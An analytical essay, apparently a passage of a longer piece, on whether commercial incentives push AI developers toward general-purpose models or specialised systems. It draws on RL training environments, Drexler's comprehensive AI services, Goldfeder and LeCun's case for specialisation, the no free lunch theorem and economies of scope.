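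OpenAI's choice of test also supports the view that training effort follows payment. It presented GPT-5.2 as a model for professional work and published its score on GDPval, a test OpenAI had built. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that GDPval covers 44 occupations from sectors that each make up more than 5% of the economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write the tasks, such as completing a tax return or preparing slides for a client, and experts then choose between the model's work and a human professional's. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. Because OpenAI chose the test's content by economic weight, a team trying to raise the score would be training the model for well-paid work, even if nobody on the team discussed revenue.

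The complaints about writing were only users' impressions, and OpenAI's announcement listed better technical writing among the improvements in one version of the model. Prose is also harder to grade automatically than code, which could explain why writing was neglected even if payment played no part.

Altman promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, said that even models meant for coding should "write well, too", and predicted that the future would mostly belong to "very good general purpose models". He didn't defend the gap as good business, and evidently saw it as a temporary effect of limited capacity. If he is right, training effort can follow payment in each release while the model still becomes good at nearly everything over several years.

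After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red", delaying several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, called it a way to decide what could be "deprioritized". The code red cannot explain GPT-5.2's writing, because the model had been in development for months and customers had been testing it for several weeks. But it shows how quickly a competitor can make a developer move its resources. OpenAI moved them into its broadest product, which hundreds of millions of people use for many purposes, so pursuing revenue did not mean choosing a narrower task.

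### What customers pay for

Anthropic is the best available example of a developer that grew through one kind of work, programming. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, and Lorica puts its revenue for all of 2023 at $41 million. Claude Code, the programming product behind much of this growth, first appeared in February 2025.

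Business users who do not code each bring in much less than programmers, an average of under $75 a month according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. On Acemoglu's reasoning, though, a market can be important even if each person in it spends little. A firm with 1,000 such employees would pay up to $900,000 a year, and office workers greatly outnumber programmers.

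Anthropic appears to have reasoned this way too, since a company that only followed its existing revenue would have been slower to expand beyond programming. In January 2026 it introduced Claude Cowork, which reads files, operates other applications and carries out multi-step office tasks. Anthropic told investors that customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product.

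Spending by task therefore does not clearly show what drives training. Office workers may spend little on a model because help with their work is worth little to them, or because the model is not yet good enough at that work to be worth more. In the second case, payment depends partly on ability. A developer that makes its model good at programming attracts programmers, whose money then justifies more training in programming. An early lead could reinforce itself even if other work would eventually pay better.

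Developers also have their own uses for programming skill. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Either company might train its models heavily in programming even if outside customers wanted something else. The motive would still be commercial, but the most important user would be the developer itself.

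A contrast between OpenAI's products illustrates the view better than the revenue figures do. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Willison (2026) concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT, although people might expect the AI they can talk to would be the smartest. He was prompted by Karpathy, who had observed that OpenAI's free and "slightly orphaned" voice mode fumbled very simple questions while its most expensive coding model could work coherently for an hour. OpenAI appears to put more effort into the products that earn more. But voice mode also has to answer quickly, which makes a large, slow model harder to use.

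### The market for simulated work

Purchases of training material come closer to showing what developers intend. A training environment is a setting in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with data in it. A task might be to produce a table of revenue by region, which an automatic grader compares with a correct one. Developers build many environments themselves and buy others from a new industry of small suppliers.

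Training effort went first to mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, and found that training on office work was growing fast. Suppliers now sell imitations of a Bloomberg financial terminal, the customer database Salesforce and the messaging program Slack. One founder expected this business to "explode" because AI developers care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Coding remained in heavy demand, but interest in mathematics may have been falling, even though its answers are easy to check. One founder said that practice at mathematics carried over less well to other abilities.

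A copy of a website for training AI costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of something as complicated as Slack can cost around $300,000. Most individual tasks sell for $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, one of the suppliers, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task. By that estimate, developers usually spend at least as much on training with a task as on buying it, so the choice of tasks matters more than their prices suggest.

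Estimates of spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts the company's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions a year. Part of the gap arises because the first figure was a plan for all environments, while the second covers only contracts for those two kinds that Anthropic had already signed. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

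More recent figures from one supplier, Mercor, are much larger. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and other professionals to write tasks and marking schemes. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer puts the company's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, double the level of four months earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that a leading developer might buy 50,000 tasks a month. That order would cost $100 million at $2,000 a task, a price he mentioned for a legal task. Foody was speaking to potential customers and had good reason to make the market sound big, but the upward trend agrees with what Barber and Denain heard.

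Some suppliers sell training for a single industry. Halluminate, which had nine employees in October 2026, tests models on financial work, finds where they fail and builds environments around the failures. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a test of 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions. In one, the model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. According to Halluminate's chief executive, four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers, and revenue is running at tens of millions of dollars a year. *RL Environments for Financial Services*, on Halluminate's website, describes the company's first focus as "economically valuable workflows". Investors are backing others with similar plans. *Plato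 raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a start-up that simulates whole jobs for AI systems to practise.

There is strong evidence that developers choose abilities for their economic value, and some evidence that training improves the abilities they choose. Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements at making slides and spreadsheets directly to extra reinforcement learning. They also say that OpenAI built its main models on GPT-4o for about 18 months, and that the gains in that period therefore came from post-training. After Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power, the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

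The market is also broadening. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as expanding from code into computer use and biology, and note growing spending on photography, music and design. A developer that buys practice in enough fields, one at a time, will end up with a broad model.

### Whether every ability needs its own budget

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a more pessimistic conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers are paying a chain of suppliers to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training would be pointless if AI systems were about to learn such things on the job, as people do, so he thinks it odd to be enthusiastic about it while expecting human-like learners soon.

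His argument shows that developers do not want to wait for a better learner, but it does not quite show that they expect training in one field to be no help in others. A company with banking customers may buy banking exercises because they bring results sooner, and may also hope that practice in hundreds of fields will teach a model how to approach unfamiliar work. Foody reported that the model Mercor trained on professional tasks also improved on GDPval and slightly on some other tests, though this is one supplier's experience with tests of fairly similar work.

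Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at many of them together only because customers want them all and developers work on each one. Test scores could look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI's analyst found what they called weak evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models up to mid-2025, which were relatively strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively weak at advanced mathematics and interpreting images, a pattern that fitted the company's known focus on coding.

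The analyst adds that in a contingent world, someone must pay for every percentage point of improvement on every test. Progress could still be broad as long as revenue and investment kept growing. If money ran short, developers would presumably cut spending on the abilities that brought in the least revenue, and the unevenness that a large budget had made tolerable would matter more.

Developers may not train for a valuable ability even when there is ample money in it. Foody asks people how much of their job involves dealing with others, and most say 60 or 70%. He estimates that only about 1% of tests measure how well a model does this. These numbers are informal, but employers clearly pay a great deal for people who can work with colleagues and customers, and by Foody's account, training has barely begun to cover that ability.

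## The view that specialised systems win

Even if developers focus their training on the abilities buyers pay for, they may put all of those abilities into one general-purpose model. Some researchers make the stronger claim that specialised systems will outcompete such models, because a system that does one job will do it better than a system that does many. Buyers would then use many narrow systems, and only the whole collection would have anything like all-round intelligence.

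### General ability from specialised parts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed this idea in detail under the name "comprehensive AI services". He argued that people would have little practical reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers at the time expected and pictured as a single agent that could do almost anything and improve itself. People value AI for the services it performs, such as translating a page or planning a route, and no single service needs every ability.

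In his model, research and development produces systems for bounded tasks. Developers interpret a client's request, suggest designs, build and test a system, watch it in use and upgrade it. AI gradually takes over these steps, so developing new services itself becomes a service. The finished products stay simpler than the process that develops them. A translation system, for example, does not need to be able to design other AI systems.

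Other systems then combine the specialised ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what the speech means. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. A coordinating system could turn a request into a list of numbers and look for services with similar numbers, much as the online retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products. If no existing service covers a request, it goes to the development services, which build a new one at a higher cost and with some delay. The collection is therefore general even though each service is narrow, and Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in his model's name as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

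Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) draws an analogy with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately. Drexler relies more on the division of labour in companies. Chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and customer-service staff can train at the same time because each group needs little of the others' knowledge, and a firm would gain almost nothing by merging their daily work.

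A system built for a bounded task can still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler expects a translation system to improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, even though it would only translate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, therefore reads Drexler's model as predicting poor returns to systems that perform many tasks, but not to general building blocks. On this reading, a system made for surgery should beat an AGI asked to perform surgery every day. But the specialised system can use general techniques, as Google Translate does with neural networks, which replaced more specialised software that analysed each sentence's grammar before translating it. Shah adds that he and Drexler probably disagree about how much generality matters.

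Shah's reading makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built from a broader one, fits it well, as a specialist made from a general building block. The awkward case for Drexler is a customer who takes the building block itself and uses it for contracts, code and holiday plans, as many people do with ChatGPT. In 2019 he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the whole of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalising on that scale could even mean. It is easier to imagine now. (Richard Ngo criticised the model, and Drexler revised it in 2023.)

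Alexander also objected that some tasks have few past examples to train on. People planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, rely instead on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepts that such work needs broad knowledge and reasoning, but counts it as one more service. That may be enough for his argument about safety, which was mainly that useful AI need not be an independent agent with open-ended goals. But it considerably weakens the case that markets favour specialised systems, because a service that reasons across most subjects is itself a broad system.

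Critics also objected that building so many separate systems would cost too much. Drexler answers that developers already make broad systems by combining narrower components, and can reuse a good component in many products. But each hand-off from one system to another can fail. If each goes right 95% of the time, a job with ten hand-offs goes right only about 60% of the time, so the specialists must be considerably better at their own parts to make up for it.

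### When a trade-off favours specialists

In February 2026, Goldfeder and three colleagues argued more directly for specialisation. One of them, Yann LeCun, is a Turing Award winner and a prominent critic of the idea of AGI. Their argument begins with ecology, where an organism that gets better at living in one niche often gets worse at living elsewhere. A generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the best combination for any of them. They conclude that selection tends to favour designs closely fitted to local conditions.

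Whether generalists actually lose depends on how much they sacrifice, a problem that the ecologist Richard Levins analysed in the 1960s. Take two environments, and plot every combination of success in the two that an organism could achieve. Levins called the resulting region a fitness set. If an organism meets environment 1 a share p of the time, its overall fitness is

W = p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are its fitness in each. *Evolutionary maintenance of genomic diversity within arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi* applies this formula to fungi that grow on two kinds of plant at once, but the environments could equally be two kinds of office work.

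Suppose a firm has as many bugs to fix as contracts to review, and wants one AI system for both. The system has a fixed capacity, and its score on each task is the share of capacity it devotes to that task, raised to a power a. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* uses a similar exponent, called the cost of generalism, for microbes that divide their enzymes between foods. A specialist puts all its capacity into one task, so it scores 1 there and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.5. A generalist splits its capacity equally between the two tasks.

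| Cost of generalism (a) | Generalist's score on each task | Specialist's average over both | Better single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | Generalist |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Specialist |

Half the capacity gives 71% of the skill when a is 0.5, so the edge of the fitness set bulges outward, but only 25% when a is 2, so the edge bends inward. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reports the same threshold in models of parasites with two kinds of host, where specialists evolve if a generalist does less than half as well on either host as the specialist. The earlier illustration with coding, legal work and poetry used square roots, an unstated assumption that favours breadth.

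The mix of tasks also matters. If nine-tenths of the firm's tasks were bug fixes, a bug-fixing specialist would average 0.9, well above the equal-split generalist in any row of the table.

The way buyers reward quality also affects whether specialists win. Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria searching for food and found that different surroundings suited different styles of swimming. They point out that a mild trade-off in performance could become a severe one in fitness if selection favours top performers out of proportion to middling ones. The same could happen in a market. Suppose buyers mostly want the best system, so they pay in proportion to the cube of its score. A generalist that scores 0.71 on both of two tasks then earns about 0.35 on each, while a specialist that scores 1 on one and 0 on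 the other averages 0.5. This might describe trading or high-stakes litigation, but probably not drafting routine emails.

Biologists do not always find trade-offs. Visher and Boots note that the correlation between a virus's success on one host and its success on another ranges from negative to positive. Some trade-offs may be hidden because an organism can still improve at everything. In yeast, the best performer at each metabolic function was a specialist, and no strain could be best at all of them, but many strains were far enough below that limit to improve at one function without getting worse at another. In a separate experiment, generalists adapted to several foods as fast as specialists did at first, but later fell behind. If AI models are at a similarly early stage, general-purpose models could keep up with specialised systems for years and still lose eventually. Nobody knows where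 the limit is, and for AI it changes whenever someone invents a better training method.

Specialists also benefit because a firm can send its software bugs to one system and its contracts to another, whereas an animal must take one body into every environment. Visher and Boots describe a model in which organisms choose their environment, and specialists can persist there even if being a generalist carries no penalty. A firm that sorts its work between two specialists scores 1 on both tasks, better than the generalist in any row of the table, but it has to pay for two systems.

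### What competition between firms selects

Goldfeder and colleagues extend the argument to markets. Companies that perform too poorly disappear, so competition spreads effective strategies and removes ineffective ones. They argue that AI models face the same pressure, and that buyers will ignore models that are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate in the fields that matter to them.

This is a reason to expect good systems to survive, but not necessarily specialised ones. If customers only require a certain standard, a general-purpose model that meets it in fifty fields will not lose them to a specialist that exceeds it in one. The specialist needs buyers who will pay for the extra quality.

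The research on firms that they cite supports a more conditional claim than the one they make. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied Levins's ideas to organisations in 1977. *Organizational ecology*, a reference article, summarises their conclusion that stable environments generally favour specialists. Uncertain environments can favour generalists, except where conditions make very different demands and each set of conditions is brief compared with the organisation's life, presumably because a generalist would then spend much of its time reorganising. Singh and Lumsden (1990) list this theory among several explanations for why organisations die, alongside being new, being small and having many competitors.

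It is not obvious which kind of environment AI is in. Demand for AI changes quickly, which might favour breadth, but developers sell each model for only a short time, and customers' needs may not change much in that time. The theory could therefore favour fairly specialised models but a developer with a broad range of products, since the developer hopes to stay in business long after any one model is retired.

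### Sharing a budget

Goldfeder and colleagues make a simpler argument from limited resources. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better on a finite set of tasks than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

That is true, but nobody sells a system for infinitely many tasks, and with two tasks the comparison is less clear. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training effort. A contract specialist that gets all 100 should be better at contracts than a general model that gets 50 for contracts and 50 for code. But a firm that needs both would compare the general model with two specialists, which get 50 units each for the same total effort. If training on one task doesn't affect the other, the two options are equally good.

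Scarcity alone leaves one broad system tied with several narrow ones, so the result depends on whether the tasks help or harm each other. If half the effort spent on each task also counts towards the other, the general model has the equivalent of 75 units of effort on each. If the tasks interfere and a fifth of the effort is wasted, it has the equivalent of 40 on each.

A generalist's budget may also grow with the range of tasks it serves. Visher and Boots discuss a theory in which generalists accumulate harmful mutations because they face selection in each environment only part of the time. This handicap can shrink if generalists are more numerous in proportion to the range of environments they live in, although they may still adapt more slowly. Similarly, a general-purpose model sold to both lawyers and programmers might bring in enough money and feedback for its developer to put as much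 effort into each task as a specialist's developer would.

### Interference inside a model

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the tasks might do harm through negative transfer, which can arise when tasks compete for space in a model or pull its weights in different directions.

Training a model on one task can make it worse at another, as in this example with only two weights. At each step, training moves the weights in a direction that reduces errors. Suppose the best direction is (1, 2) for code and (1, −1) for contracts. The effect of a small step on a task is proportional to the sum of the products of the matching parts of the step's direction and the task's best direction. A small step in the code direction therefore improves code by 1 + 4 = 5 units but worsens contracts by 1 unit, because 1 − 2 = −1. A similar step in the contracts direction improves contracts by 2 units and worsens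 code by 1.

If the developer trains on both and adds the directions together, the model moves along (2, 1). Performance then improves by 4 on code and by 1 on contracts, less than it would in separate models. If the best direction for contracts had been (1, 1), the combined step would have improved code by 8 and contracts by 5, more than separate training would. Whether negative transfer occurs therefore depends on which tasks the developer combines.

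Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They take their account of negative transfer, in which learning one task harms performance on another, from a 2017 review, and do not measure how common or large the effect is in current language models. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because almost everything else in their case depends on how common negative transfer is. Tasks should also compete less for capacity as models grow, though larger models cost more to run.

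Goldfeder and colleagues find support for this view in the design of some large models, which contain many sub-networks, often called experts, and send each piece of input to only a few of them. They take this design as evidence that sharing everything does not work, and they call such models only "seemingly" general. Drexler had used a similar example in 2019, a translation system with thousands of small experts that began as identical networks and specialised during training.

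Developers also use experts to increase a model's capacity without much extra computation. Drexler notes that the increase can be a hundredfold or more, since most of the model is idle at any moment. The experts in his example specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning rather than in subjects that match anyone's job, so nobody could detach one and sell it as a contract reviewer. Routing shows that division of labour is useful inside a model, but a customer still buys a single product that handles many tasks. Specialisation in this sense could therefore win even if general-purpose models took the entire market.

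Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which set a new standard of accuracy in predicting protein shapes. They think a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to match a specialist at either. This seems right for tasks with so little in common, but it is less persuasive for contracts and code, which both require careful reading of long documents full of defined terms.

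Goldfeder and colleagues also anticipate an objection from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those based on human knowledge of a field. Google's move away from grammatical analysis in translation is an example. They accept the lesson but distinguish knowing about proteins from concentrating on them. Developers may need to know less and less biology to build a protein system, but the system may still benefit from training on proteins alone. The distinction is sound, but it leaves open how much benefit remains once a broad model has enough computing power to learn about proteins along with everything else.

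### What "no free lunch" proves

The most mathematical part of the case is its appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that any two search methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. More exactly, take a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a value, and methods that never test the same candidate twice. For any methods A and B, any number of tests m and any sequence of values d that the tests might reveal,

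Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where P is the probability of seeing those values and the sum runs over every possible problem f, meaning every way of assigning values to the candidates.

A game with three closed boxes in a row illustrates this. Each box is empty or holds a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes, starting with the left one. Under method A, a player who finds a coin opens the middle box next, and one who finds nothing opens the right-hand box. Method B does the reverse. Over all eight arrangements, each method finds eight coins, an average of one per game, and no other method could do better.

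Now suppose coins tend to occur together, so that the arrangements "coin, empty, coin" and "empty, coin, empty" never happen. Over the remaining six, method A finds seven coins and method B finds five. Method A does better because it suits a world where neighbouring boxes tend to match. The theorem still holds, because it covers all possible problems and this world excludes two of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably use the no free lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that require success at anything computable, since no method can be better than the rest across every conceivable problem. They also use it to explain why specialised systems win, but it gives that claim much weaker support because it applies to specialists too. Averaged over all possible problems, a superb protein predictor is no better than guesswork, because in most of those problems the values follow no learnable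 pattern.

Real tasks are a tiny and unusual selection of all possible problems. Contracts, bug reports and medical notes all use language, refer to the same physical world and benefit from consistent reasoning. A single model can exploit what they share, just as method A would work for coins, mushrooms or anything else found in clusters. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that better performance requires assumptions about the problems a system will face. But a buyer choosing between a specialist and a general-purpose model would need to know how broad a set of problems can be while still allowing useful assumptions, and the theorem does not show this.

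Their point about planning has a similar limitation. Computer scientists have proved that some general forms of planning become impractically slow in the worst case, and an agent that deals with only a few kinds of situation may avoid those cases. But a broad system need not solve the worst cases either, because its customers want things like delivery schedules and travel plans, which people can make without special training.

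### General or universal intelligence

LeCun provoked a public argument about these ideas in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he told a podcast there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He said people are under the illusion that they are general, and he used chess to show how badly they do at tasks that do not suit their brains. He said machines easily beat people at chess because people cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

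Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, a term from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" to describe a system whose design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close. He also found it remarkable that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

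Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither, so they are not confusing the two. They argue that even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems. People think their own intelligence is general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do.

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it has to learn. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources or what it can do with limited ones. Hassabis's definition is too generous for a buyer, who needs a model to learn a task such as bookkeeping in a limited time. But the reply to him uses a standard that has no commercial importance, because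 a minute fraction of all possible problems could still include every job that anyone has ever paid for.

### Fast learning as a kind of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end.

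This is a surprisingly broad ambition for a paper that argues for specialisation. The paper describes its definition as closest to Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, but objects to calling it general. It favours a variety of models and modules over a single design meant to do everything. But it seeks to maximise the ability to take on unfamiliar work, which a narrow system by definition lacks.

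The "no free lunch" theorem would also count against Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal if they applied it as strictly as they do to AGI, because no learner can adapt fastest to every possible problem. They avoid this by including only tasks with some utility, and leave open whether economic value or social agreement should decide what is useful. Developers of general-purpose models can limit their goal in the same way. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for instance, covers only "most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues reject that definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks, not because it is too demanding.

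Their proposal therefore resembles Drexler's, since in both a broad capacity for development produces specialised products. The commercial result would depend on how much time and labour adaptation required. If it took months and a team of engineers, companies that had already mastered a field would have a lasting advantage there. If a system could learn any useful job in an afternoon, a firm with fifty kinds of work might well run fifty specialists, but it could make them all from a single model bought from one developer.

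## The view that buyers pay for generality

Many buyers have mixed work that changes from month to month, and some of that work loses its value if one part goes wrong. The view opposed to specialisation is that these buyers pay for breadth itself, and that a narrow system can lose customers even if it is excellent at its own task. This argument draws on criticism of Drexler's 2019 model and on the economics of production.

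### Tasks that do not come apart

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, responded to Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in a 2019 essay, *Comments on CAIS*. He agreed with much of the model and thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. But he doubted that a collection of narrow services could compete with such a system once it existed.

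One reason was that many complex tasks do not divide into separate parts. Ngo's example was writing the essay itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and it kept changing as he wrote. That impression came from conversations and reading and drew on wide background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that a general system might have internal parts, but he objected to people deciding what each part does and how the parts exchange work, because systems that learn such divisions in training tend to do better.

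The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point about jobs in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suspected that most people could not break their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating them all would automate the job. Other people's jobs look easier to divide because we know less about them. This is an informal observation, and radiologists may also keep their jobs for legal reasons.

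Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to put them in one system. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a theorem that supports him in an ideal case. If a general model makes the best possible predictions on a mixture of tasks, it also does so on each task in the mixture, so no specialist can beat it. A specialist may have learned to treat two situations alike because its task never required it to distinguish them. The general model then does strictly better on any mixture where the distinction matters. The theorem shows that breadth need not reduce quality. But real models always fall short of the best possible predictions, and the theorem doesn't show how much breadth reduces quality in a model of limited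 size.

People pick up new tasks quickly, and an AI system that could do the same would save its owner from repeatedly retraining narrow services. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. He also expected that combining narrow services to do unfamiliar jobs would require a broad understanding of the world. If so, even a firm that bought only narrow services would need something general to coordinate them.

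### Drexler's revision

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Language models had instead shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code, answer medical questions and hold a conversation. He also thought language models had considerably, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single agent with very general abilities would be needlessly complex.

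He kept much of the original model. Developers still adapted general models to particular tasks because the adapted versions performed better, cost less and were more reliable. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He also expected leading products to combine several models, and still saw no persuasive case for building one powerful agent to do everything.

On the revised view, a general model can be an input to specialised products as well as a competitor to them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) models this relationship with two cost formulas. A general model with performance α₀ costs α₀² to build, and a specialist pays (α₁ − α₀)² to raise its performance to α₁. If ten fields each need a performance of 10, building a separate system for each from nothing costs 100 per field, or 1,000 in total. Building a general model with a performance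 of 8 costs 64, and adapting it costs another 4 per field, for a total of 104. The squares are a convenient assumption, and a different formula would give a different saving.

Specializing a general model is much easier than broadening a specialized one. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) notes that a company can fit a general model to a field fairly easily, by training a small set of extra weights or letting the model look up documents. To broaden a specialized model, developers usually have to rebuild it from a more general one. A developer unsure which fields will pay therefore has a good reason to start with a general model.

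### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into a system, which helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler approach that uses far more computation, through search or learning, overtakes that system. Sutton attributes this to computing power getting steadily cheaper while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount.

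Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with the important addition of learning through self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

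Sutton was writing about general methods, and many of his examples are narrow systems, such as a chess machine, Go programs and speech recognisers. His lesson therefore does not imply that general-purpose models will win, so Goldfeder and colleagues can accept it and still favour systems that concentrate on one field.

The lesson indirectly supports the case for generality. A broad model would be extremely expensive if experts in every field had to write down what they knew. A method that needs little of that knowledge can move to another field for the price of data and computing power.

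*JustGoal* (2026) reports an experiment that partly separates the effects of expert knowledge and narrow focus. The general-purpose model Fable 5.1 wrote kernels, small programs that perform heavy calculations on computer chips. It worked either from a goal alone or inside a specialised harness, software that supplied expert knowledge and set procedures. In agreement with Sutton, when a kernel had to handle just one size of input, the harness brought no overall gain and supplying expert knowledge had no consistent benefit.

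Narrowing the job still helped, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect. A kernel for one fixed configuration avoids what the paper calls the "generality tax" of covering every workload. But a general-purpose model wrote that specialised kernel, so a customer who wants specialised software may do best to pay for a general model that can produce it.

### One model for ten markets

One general model may also be cheaper to supply than many narrow ones. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) find significant economies of scope in foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. They also find significant economies of scale, which come from selling more of the same product. In their earlier paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they write that the potential market for these models could eventually include the whole economy.

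Suppose a developer has no rivals and could serve ten tasks. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a specialist model for one task costs 30 to train. A general model for all ten costs 150 and earns 90% as much on each task as a specialist would. The table shows the developer's profit after training costs.

| What each task is worth to a specialist | Ten specialists | One general model |
|---|---|---|
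| 20 | Not worth building | 30 |
| 40 | 100 | 210 |
| 200 | 1,700 | 1,650 |

At 40 per task, the specialists bring in 400 and cost 300, while the general model brings in 360 and costs only 150. At 20 per task, no specialist can recover its cost of 30, but the general model still brings in 180, which covers its cost. When tasks are worth between about 17 and 30 each, only the general model is profitable, so only a general model would serve small markets in that range, which might include a little-spoken language or the regulations of a minor industry.

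The general model loses its advantage when tasks are very valuable. It saves 150 in training but earns a tenth less revenue. Once each task is worth more than 150, the lost revenue exceeds the saving, and even a developer without rivals would prefer ten specialists. The general model's cost must also be spread over enough tasks. When each task is worth 40, it beats separate specialists only if it serves at least six tasks.

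Uneven demand can leave small markets without a product. Suppose one task is worth 100 and the other nine are worth 10 each. The general model would make a profit of 21, while a specialist for the valuable task would make 70. A developer choosing between them would build the specialist and ignore the other nine tasks. The general model would be more profitable only if the nine small markets were worth more than about 144 in total.

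The leading developers' stated goals are broad enough to take advantage of such savings. OpenAI wants systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described AGI as able to do almost any mental task that people can. Altman has predicted that the future belongs mostly to general-purpose models, and Anthropic is interested in the whole market for knowledge work. These statements describe ambitions and expected markets, but they don't establish that the companies built general agents because of economies of scope. The companies may also want prestige or scientific achievement.

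### If buyers take only the best

The result could change if other companies can build the specialists and buyers always choose the best product, whatever its price. At 40 per task, specialists then win all ten markets and the general model earns nothing. At 20 per task, specialists still cannot cover their costs, so the general model stays on the market.

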